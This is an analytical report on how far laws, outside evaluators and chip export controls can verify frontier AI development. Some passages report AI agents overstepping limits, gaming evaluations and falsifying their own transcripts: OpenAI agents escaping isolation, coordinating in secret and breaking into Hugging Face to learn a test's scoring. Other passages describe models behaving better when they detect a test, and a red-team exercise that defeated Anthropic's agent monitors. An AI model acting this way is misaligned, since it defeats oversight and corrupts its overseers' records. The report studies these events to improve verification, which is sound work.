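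China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public, regardless of the model's size. Providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Regulators can inspect providers, require them to explain their training data and algorithms, and suspend their services. The measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train a very large model for its own use without having any obligations under these rules, although other Chinese laws might still apply.

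| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | As in California | As in California | Providers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties above 10^25 FLOP | Providers of generative AI services to the public |
| Link to the territory | None stated | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | Stated only for the company filing | Model placed on the EU market | Service offered to the public in China |
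| Who receives confidential reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | European Commission | Internet regulator and other authorities |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 | Without undue delay | Prompt reporting of illegal content |
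| Who can check | Attorney general, through general legal powers | Attorney general and the new office | Annual outside auditor and attorney general | Commission and its experts | Regulators, by inspection |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Suspension of the service, plus penalties under other laws |

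The European rules come closest to what verifying a compute limit would require, because the Commission can find out how large a training run was and examine the model. But the Commission learns about the run from the developer, and none of these laws sets up an independent search for undeclared runs.

These laws also largely leave out governments. New York and Illinois define a covered "person" as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental organisation, so government-run programmes appear to fall outside both acts. California's SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The EU Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. These exemptions make sense in laws meant to govern companies, but they cover the work that would worry a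 rival state most.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees can sometimes reveal what an authority has no power to inspect. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting certain problems. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger, or that the company has violated the act. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company who can address the problem. An employee who sues must show that the report probably contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

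A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem through it, and inform its directors every quarter. The Illinois General Assembly adopted similar rules. New York's act has no whistleblower section, although general employment law may still protect staff there.

The California provision covers only employees responsible for safety incidents. An engineer without that responsibility who noticed a hidden training run would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The provision also does not protect employees who report to a foreign government or an international inspector. If countries wanted insiders to help verify a treaty, they would have to add inspectors to the list of people employees may approach. An employee in a secret government programme would still be taking a far greater risk than one in a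 private company.

### California's first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published in November (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), explains the reasoning behind the law. AI companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose the evidence. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and the evidence these bodies gather informs later laws.

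The statute provides for disclosure more clearly than for checking what developers disclose. Companies and members of the public send reports through an online portal described on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES must review developers' incident reports, but the California Legislature did not give it the power to enter a company, test a model or demand the full assessment behind a summary. A developer that removes sensitive material from a published document must keep the original for five years. This preserves evidence, but Cal OES has no routine right to read it.

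The state can compare a company's framework with its later reports, follow up a tip from an employee, or open an investigation under the general powers of the attorney general. These methods work better when the state already has a reason for suspicion. It could easily miss an omission that nobody inside the company reports and that contradicts no published document.

The public can check even less, because incident reports and summaries of internal risk are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised, combined information about incidents, so the law's first year will end before the first official summary is due. Even then, readers will not be able to tell whether a company had no incidents or did not report them.

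Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its arrangements for evaluating models and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Officials still have to settle basic matters, such as how detailed a framework should be and how to prioritize incident reports.

Part of the difficulty is the narrow definition of an incident. Under SB 53, theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Other harm counts if a catastrophic risk has materialised. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception. A company could therefore lose its weights to a foreign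 intelligence service and have no duty to report the theft under this law, provided nobody was hurt. This is a serious omission for a government trying to limit the spread of dangerous models.

By January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend any needed changes to the state's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider whether people outside the company could verify that the law covers a developer or model. At present, they would often have to estimate the training compute to do so.

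### The suit against OpenAI

California's most prominent enforcement action so far relies on older laws. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over its testing of AI agents, including those that broke into the AI hosting platform Hugging Face in July. The claims concern unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it develops and tests AI, and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.

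The complaint alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. If the court accepts this, a law in California, OpenAI's home state, will have given some protection to people abroad, though Australia would still be relying on an American official to bring the case.

The complaint also cites more than 80 occasions when OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. OpenAI reported these incidents itself, and they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta's office argues that the full extent of the problem remains unknown because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. Its spokesperson said it had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with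 the attorney general (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The spokesperson also said the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

No court has ruled on any of this. If Bonta's account is right, an attorney general could not establish everything that had happened at a company in his own state, even after serving it with a subpoena. A foreign verifier without a subpoena would presumably find this harder.

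SB 53's definitions may help explain why the state chose older laws. A break-in that injures nobody and costs far less than $1 billion fits poorly into its incident categories, and when agents misbehave during an evaluation, it also matters what the evaluation was designed to provoke. Unfair competition law lets the state argue instead that the company's public assurances were misleading. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports the allegation that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, despite promising strict controls and constant oversight.

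The remedies differ as well. The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per proven violation against each defendant, so the penalties for 400 violations by one defendant would equal one maximum fine under SB 53. It also wants the court to make OpenAI change its conduct and give up profits from the alleged misconduct, whereas SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines. An order to change how a company tests its models could matter much more than a fine, though it would bind only the defendants.

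Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states demanding information from OpenAI about the July incident, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. At least eight states had already sued the company over alleged harm to ChatGPT users. Those lawsuits concern a consumer product, so they provide little evidence about how well governments can supervise AI training.

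### A possible federal law, and non-binding commitments

Congress may replace the state rules. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would set national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, and a developer's duties would depend partly on its size.

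In mid-September the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December. The office of Lori Trahan, a cosponsor, said the bill would bring the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws under federal control.

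The wider package grew out of a draft that would block state laws on how developers build AI models. The ban would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. The draft would leave general consumer protection laws in place, so a suit like California's, which relies partly on a general law against unfair business practices, might still be possible even if SB 53 were blocked. A national audit system would also give the federal government something more uniform to show a treaty partner than three sets of state records.

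The White House Accord on Super Intelligence and version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework are non-binding, so an authority cannot fine anyone simply for departing from them. Such commitments can still be enforced indirectly in some cases. If a large developer copied one into its framework under SB 53, California could penalise the developer for breaking it. A company that advertised its compliance while secretly doing the opposite might also face a claim that it had misled the public. Both routes require that the company made the promise and that a court has jurisdiction over the company.

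### A developer abroad

To see how far these laws reach, suppose a foreign company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in its own country and never offers it in the territory whose law is in question.

New York's act would not apply, because the New York State Senate's text covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. The EU rules for general-purpose models would not apply either, since nobody has placed the model on the EU market. China's Interim Measures would not apply to the company as long as it offered no service to the public in China.

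SB 53 is less clear. The California Legislature defined a frontier developer without mentioning where it is based or where it trains its models, so the law, read literally, covers the foreign company. But California courts generally presume that a state law does not govern conduct outside the state unless the legislature clearly intended it to. They would also need jurisdiction over the company, which is hard to establish if it does no business in California. The Illinois law has the same ambiguity, except for its filing requirement, which applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in Illinois.

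Winning that legal argument would achieve little. A company with no staff, customers or assets in California could ignore the fine. California might not even know that the model existed, because the law relies on the developer to disclose it.

The result changes if the company posts the model's weights publicly online. Under SB 53, making a model available for others to use or copy counts as deployment, and the model might fall under New York's act if a business there ran the weights. Most duties would still fall on the distant developer, and if its revenue were below $500 million, the fines would not apply even in theory.

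The laws still apply when a domestic company moves its training abroad. SB 53 imposes duties on the developer wherever its chips are, and New York's law covers any frontier model that the developer deploys in the state. An American company that trained a model in an overseas data centre and sold it to New Yorkers would have to follow New York's disclosure rules.

### Whether market access spreads the rules

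Foreign companies that want customers in a jurisdiction may follow its law even when they could legally avoid it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* argues that SB 53 already works as a national standard, since most major AI companies operate in California and are unlikely to keep different safety practices for different states. Davis Wright Tremaine makes the same point about the three state laws together. Dougherty reports that Illinois lawmakers estimate the three states account for roughly 40% of the American AI market. Few companies would give up that much of the market to avoid publishing a framework.

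This is good evidence about American companies, which would find it hard to leave California or New York, but it does not show that a Chinese laboratory with mostly Chinese customers would change its behaviour. The 40% figure is also a share of the American market, while the relevant figure for a foreign company is the share of its own revenue that comes from those states.

Europe offers a better test, because most of the leading developers operating there are foreign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, which suggests that access to a large market can influence companies based elsewhere. According to GovAI, a research organisation, the code commits signatories to describing how they intend their models to behave, among other things. Meta refused to sign but remained subject to the AI Act.

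Companies can also withhold models from a market, at least for a time. Lidiard, Vereschak and colleagues (2026), in GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, observe that frontier developers have sometimes released models late in the EU and the UK, or not at all. Regulation is one possible reason, but commercial priorities or technical preparation could also explain this. A company that keeps a model out of one market can still train it, sell it elsewhere and use it internally.

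Market access therefore seems most useful for spreading disclosure rules that cost little compared with the sales at stake. The same companies might react differently to a rule that delayed their best model by six months. None of the three state laws caps training compute, so a foreign developer could comply fully and still train as large a model as it liked. A government building a model for its armed forces has no sales to lose, so threatening to close a market to that model would have no effect.

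## What outside evaluators inside AI companies have been able to check

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the company, where they can see unreleased models and internal records and question staff. California's regulators have no such routine access, so the evaluators' work is some of the best evidence of what an inspector could learn from a largely cooperative developer. The practice grew out of outside testing, which OpenAI has supported since GPT-4 by giving evaluators early versions of its models before release. Such tests show how a model responds to the tester, but little about how the company trained the model or uses it internally.

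### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic announced an arrangement with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

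OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, each for a specific task. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for successful results. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

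Apollo's terms are the easiest to set beside METR's at Anthropic, because both organisations are sending in teams of six.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Internal systems, much as the company's own risk teams have | Models, training data and records relevant to four agreed claims |
| Conversations with staff | Much as with a colleague | Employees whom OpenAI has approved, though Apollo can suggest others |
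| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Internal Slack messages, and material withheld for security, technical or intellectual property reasons |
| Publication | No company veto, with redactions in predefined categories | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. It may redact the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

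These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story on Boise State Public Radio's website, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that interviews matter because employees can point out an evaluator's blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz raises an objection that matters more for verification, which is that none of the four assignments involves checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

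The evaluators' independence also varies. The companies choose who reviews them. METR takes donations but no payment from the developers it assesses, though it uses their models for free. Anthropic will pay another evaluator, Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Employees may also hesitate to talk to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three people in the autumn for what it called violations of its policy on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC, in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

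Both programmes are voluntary, so either company can decline to renew them. Apollo's engagement lasts four months. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, so a non-binding promise may have had some effect. The evaluators can criticise a company publicly but cannot fine it or stop a release. OpenAI's own safety and security committee has more power. Zico Kolter, a member, testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the company.

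### The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

The most detailed published example of such access is an investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI. Two of the investigators came from METR and the third from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

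The investigators worked mainly from two sets of records: more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on an unsanctioned message board, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

From this they established that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI had given them a cybersecurity test in which many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, and they did so even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

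The investigators learned much more because OpenAI extended their access beyond the two days first planned. On the first visit, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they reported the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice. On the third visit, it gave them a much broader set, covering agents that had used the main message board whether or not they had shown signs of an attack.

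To test whether this set of transcripts was complete, the investigators took 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity. A sample of 100 cannot prove much more than that, because even if every message matched, about 3% could still be missing. OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, which weakens the test. Hugging Face provided one outside check. It reported cutting off the intruders on 13 July, and the transcripts support that date. An inspector could test a data centre's logs in the same way, by comparing one set of records with another that should agree with it.

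A second problem was that the agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments in falsification, but they could not rule out subtler ones. An inspected party can therefore hand over false logs in good faith, a problem that verifiers of older technologies would rarely have faced.

The investigators also had far more transcripts than they could read. Even if each held only a million tokens, and many were longer, one person would need more than 30 years of full-time reading to get through them. The investigators used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had taken part in the attack, for most of the analysis. The copies made errors that people took some time to notice, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had misled them.

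The seven questions OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, what remedies it planned or how the behaviour arose in training. The agreed period also excluded the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away, or search the company's infrastructure directly. METR had earlier proposed a fuller inquiry that would trace misbehaviour to its causes in training, which The Decoder reports could take weeks or months.

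OpenAI limited how much of the agents' raw reasoning the investigators could quote, but they noted no other important redactions beyond those marked in the text. In a footnote, they say they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about what to write and redact. They stand by their conclusions, but readers cannot tell what a less dependent investigator would have written.

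### What longer access revealed

METR spent about eleven weeks examining how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. In its report of 5 November, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, according to the passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, though with considerable uncertainty.

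Seeing test scores for unreleased models led METR to raise its estimate. METR also compared Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and found that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Its access also helped it discount weak evidence. In informal polls, employees had put their own speed-up as high as twelvefold, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave these answers little weight, partly because faster individuals do not make a whole company equally fast.

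METR also saw figures on training compute and is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration in capability. Someone verifying a compute limit would want to see similar figures. But the finding complicates the use of a fixed compute threshold, which becomes outdated sooner if capability accelerates for other reasons.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in its report of about 100 pages. The review was separate from the embedded programme announced in October, and its terms let Anthropic redact anything. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*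 (2026) includes his full statement.

With access, evaluators can also find out whether a safeguard works. In early 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the software that monitors the company's agents with only modest effort. However, according to METR (2026), monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost immediately. A similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which METR listed in October, also found new vulnerabilities. Company documents probably would not have revealed these weaknesses, because the companies did not know about them.

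### Checking companies against their promises from outside

People without access have to compare a company's promises with what it publishes. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* did this for one promise in May 2025. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4, its fourth level of safety measures, by the time any model reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, its policy set out broad thresholds for ASL-4 but lacked the detailed warning tests Anthropic had originally promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

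Whether this counts as a breach depends on which version of the promise applies, and Anthropic alone decided when to replace the old version. The company posted a marked-up document showing the change on its website, but readers had to look for it. Anyone who scores a company against its current policy could give a perfect score to one that had quietly lowered its standard.

Broader assessments are limited because disclosure is much easier to score than conduct. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) awards points for individual disclosures, such as the name of the program the company uses to collect web pages and how site owners can opt out. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* assesses Anthropic's disclosures on the same subject. A point shows that a company has explained its practice but doesn't establish whether the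 company follows it. Surveys have a similar limit. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that government institutes and private evaluators had tested early and final versions of its o3 model, which is useful information but still the company's own account.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it detects a test, a problem that neither full access nor any contract can remove. Apollo and OpenAI found evidence of this in earlier joint research, as UA.News notes in *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

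Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of difficult situations, but recognises nine out of ten tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those. It then fails only 1% of the tests. An evaluator who runs 100 tests has a 37% chance of seeing no failures, and running more tests of the same kind would only measure the misleading 1% more precisely.

One remedy is to read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used another AI to review this reasoning and judged that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) adds that OpenAI's answers to a checklist increased METR's confidence that the results were not misleading. METR therefore relied partly on OpenAI's word and partly on the assumption that the written reasoning reflects what drives the model. Apollo's assignment at OpenAI includes testing a similar assumption, that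 the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion would be detectable.

Evaluators can also study records of real use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. But the Hugging Face agents suggest that a model's belief that it is being checked can change its behaviour even when the belief is wrong. The agents thought that a grader would read their transcripts, and they put considerable effort into ways of falsifying them, although OpenAI was not using such a grader.

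Even a model that never notices it is being tested may act differently in other settings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very hard to ensure results hold outside the settings tested. This is even harder with large groups of agents, since each may react to what the others do.

An agreement that requires safety tests is harder to rely on than one that limits the size of training runs, because a model's behaviour during a test does not affect how many operations were used to train it.

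### What would carry over to an agreement between states

The most useful access terms for negotiators to borrow are redaction categories fixed in advance, the right to say publicly when a redaction weakens a conclusion, and the right to report a refusal. The Hugging Face case suggests adding a right to return, since the first visit produced less than a quarter of the transcripts that the investigators eventually used. There is also a modest precedent for reciprocal inspection. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an exercise in which the rival companies Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models in early 2026.

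Protecting secrets would be harder. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to public models. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but an organisation that holds secrets from several developers is an obvious target for spies. If the inspectors answered to a rival government, McCandlish's objection to publishing a roadmap would apply to the confidential report as well as the public one.

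Inspectors would also need scarce skills. METR worked most closely with the two people it considered best informed about measuring research acceleration at Anthropic, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data. A team with less training, or with a host who answered only the question asked, might have settled on one of the earlier views.

Much of the evaluators' success depended on conditions that rival states would not share. The companies had consented, and a court could enforce the contracts they signed. OpenAI chose the dates and scope of the Hugging Face investigation. It had wiped the message board for one period, and Wijk and colleagues accepted its assurance that no critical steps from that period were missing. Relying on the company in this way is reasonable in a short inquiry with a cooperative host, but a government holding back its own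 AI programme because of the findings would probably want proof. It would also want someone to look for undeclared data centres, whereas these evaluators started from the systems and records the company showed them.

METR has to keep companies willing to invite it back, and admits that this influences how it writes. A treaty could improve on this arrangement by giving inspectors a legal right of entry, so that they would have less reason to soften their reports.

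## How far one state's controls on chips, cloud access and models reach abroad

American export controls on AI chips are the strongest attempt any state has made to limit AI development in another country without that country's consent. They reach abroad because American companies design most of the chips, and because the "foreign direct product rule" extends American law to many goods that foreign factories make with American technology. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan can therefore need a licence from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before it goes to Shanghai.

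The controls restrict only certain buyers, so a developer in the United States can still train as large a model as its chips allow. Even perfect enforcement would therefore not put a global limit on training. But the enforcement record is good evidence of how much one state can prevent, and find out, beyond its borders.

### How the rules changed after October 2022

BIS first restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022, setting limits on how fast a chip could do arithmetic and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic roughly as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data more slowly, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* The H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before Washington blocked it, according to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*.

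The October 2023 US rules blocked one redesigned chip and led to another, the H20. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement in April 2025. Washington lifted the restriction that July, but by then China had its own reasons to discourage the purchases, and it restricted H20 imports itself. A treaty that defines controlled chips by their specifications would probably lead to similar redesigns.

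The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was much broader. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country and to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

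In December 2025 the US government loosened the controls further by agreeing to let Nvidia sell the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, to approved Chinese customers. The terms, which BIS published in the Federal Register in January 2026, cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must also screen its users to prevent prohibited organisations from using the chips remotely.

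### The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad

A company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent one. The 2023 rules barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but did not specify whether this covered a data centre that rented computing time to such an entity. Many companies assumed it did not. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became top-ten importers of AI chips, partly to supply Chinese customers.

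On 16 November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued an interim rule on remote access, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will give covered companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Covered companies are those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia.

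Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. At the H100's peak of about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, its TPP is 2,000 × 8 = 16,000, and 16-bit arithmetic at half the speed gives the same result. The threshold is therefore

12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 chips.

The Vanguard USA (2026) attributes the same figure for both the H100 and the H200 to TechCrunch. Nvidia's 2026 chips average nearly four times the performance of an H100, so fewer than 200 of them would reach the limit.

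This is far below the scale of frontier training. At the useful speed assumed earlier, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. Forty data centres just under the limit would together have the 30,000 chips needed to do it in 96 days, but they would have to be linked to work on one model. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to linked data centres as a group if they share resources and workloads as a unified whole.

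The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a data centre in Malaysia starts renting more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if nobody planned this when the chips arrived. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to obtain one. BIS separately added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt from this second requirement.

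BIS cannot see who is using a data centre in Johor, so it depends on what customers tell the data centre and what the data centre tells the exporter. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects exporters to keep records of the checks foreign data centres carry out on their customers, including checks on who owns those customers. If a data centre will not supply enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before going ahead.

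The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses what an online shop or social media site shows its users. The same chips could run one of these systems or train a language model, so whether a licence is needed depends on the workload, which BIS has no independent way to observe.

The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. For years, BIS advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside the export regulations because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rules already prohibited such rentals, but Morrison Foerster calls that position contestable. Companies could challenge it in court, unless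 Congress settles the matter first.

Pressuring the countries that host data centres may achieve more than pressuring the data centres' customers. BIS threatened import restrictions, among other measures, against countries that tolerate evasion. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister announced in the same month that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Records that a host government collects under its own law would be much more useful to a verifier than a customer's assurance.

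### What the licence records show

On 19 November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced the release of the Commerce Department's records of applications to sell AI chips to China. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and 11 May 2026. BIS had approved 879,868, about a quarter, according to *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026), which takes the total from the records.

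The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). All four are now on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, although only Tencent was on it when BIS approved the sales.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that none of the approved chips had shipped by 11 May. *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, reports that Nvidia later told investors it had shipped a fraction of the H200s it was allowed to. Nvidia has since stopped the shipments, and there is no public figure for how many chips arrived.

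The gap between approvals and deliveries is large enough to change any estimate of Chinese computing power. If every approved chip matched an H100, the licences would cover about as much compute as Huawei is likely to produce in all of 2026. An analyst who counted approvals as deliveries would have added that much to China's total.

Licence applications are also weak evidence of where the chips will end up, because applicants assess the risk of their own sales. According to the committee, Nvidia and AMD described the risk of diversion as low in every application. The committee also alleges that Nvidia proposed to sell through possible smuggling fronts. Nvidia replied that the licences came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

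### How many chips have been diverted

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most thorough public estimate of how many chips reached China in breach of the controls. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all AI compute in China and 3% of the world's. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered the country, not those that Chinese companies rented abroad.

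Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways, one based on chips missing from the legitimate supply chain and the other on chips for sale in China. The two estimates should roughly agree, because every smuggled chip has to leave that supply chain and then reach a Chinese buyer.

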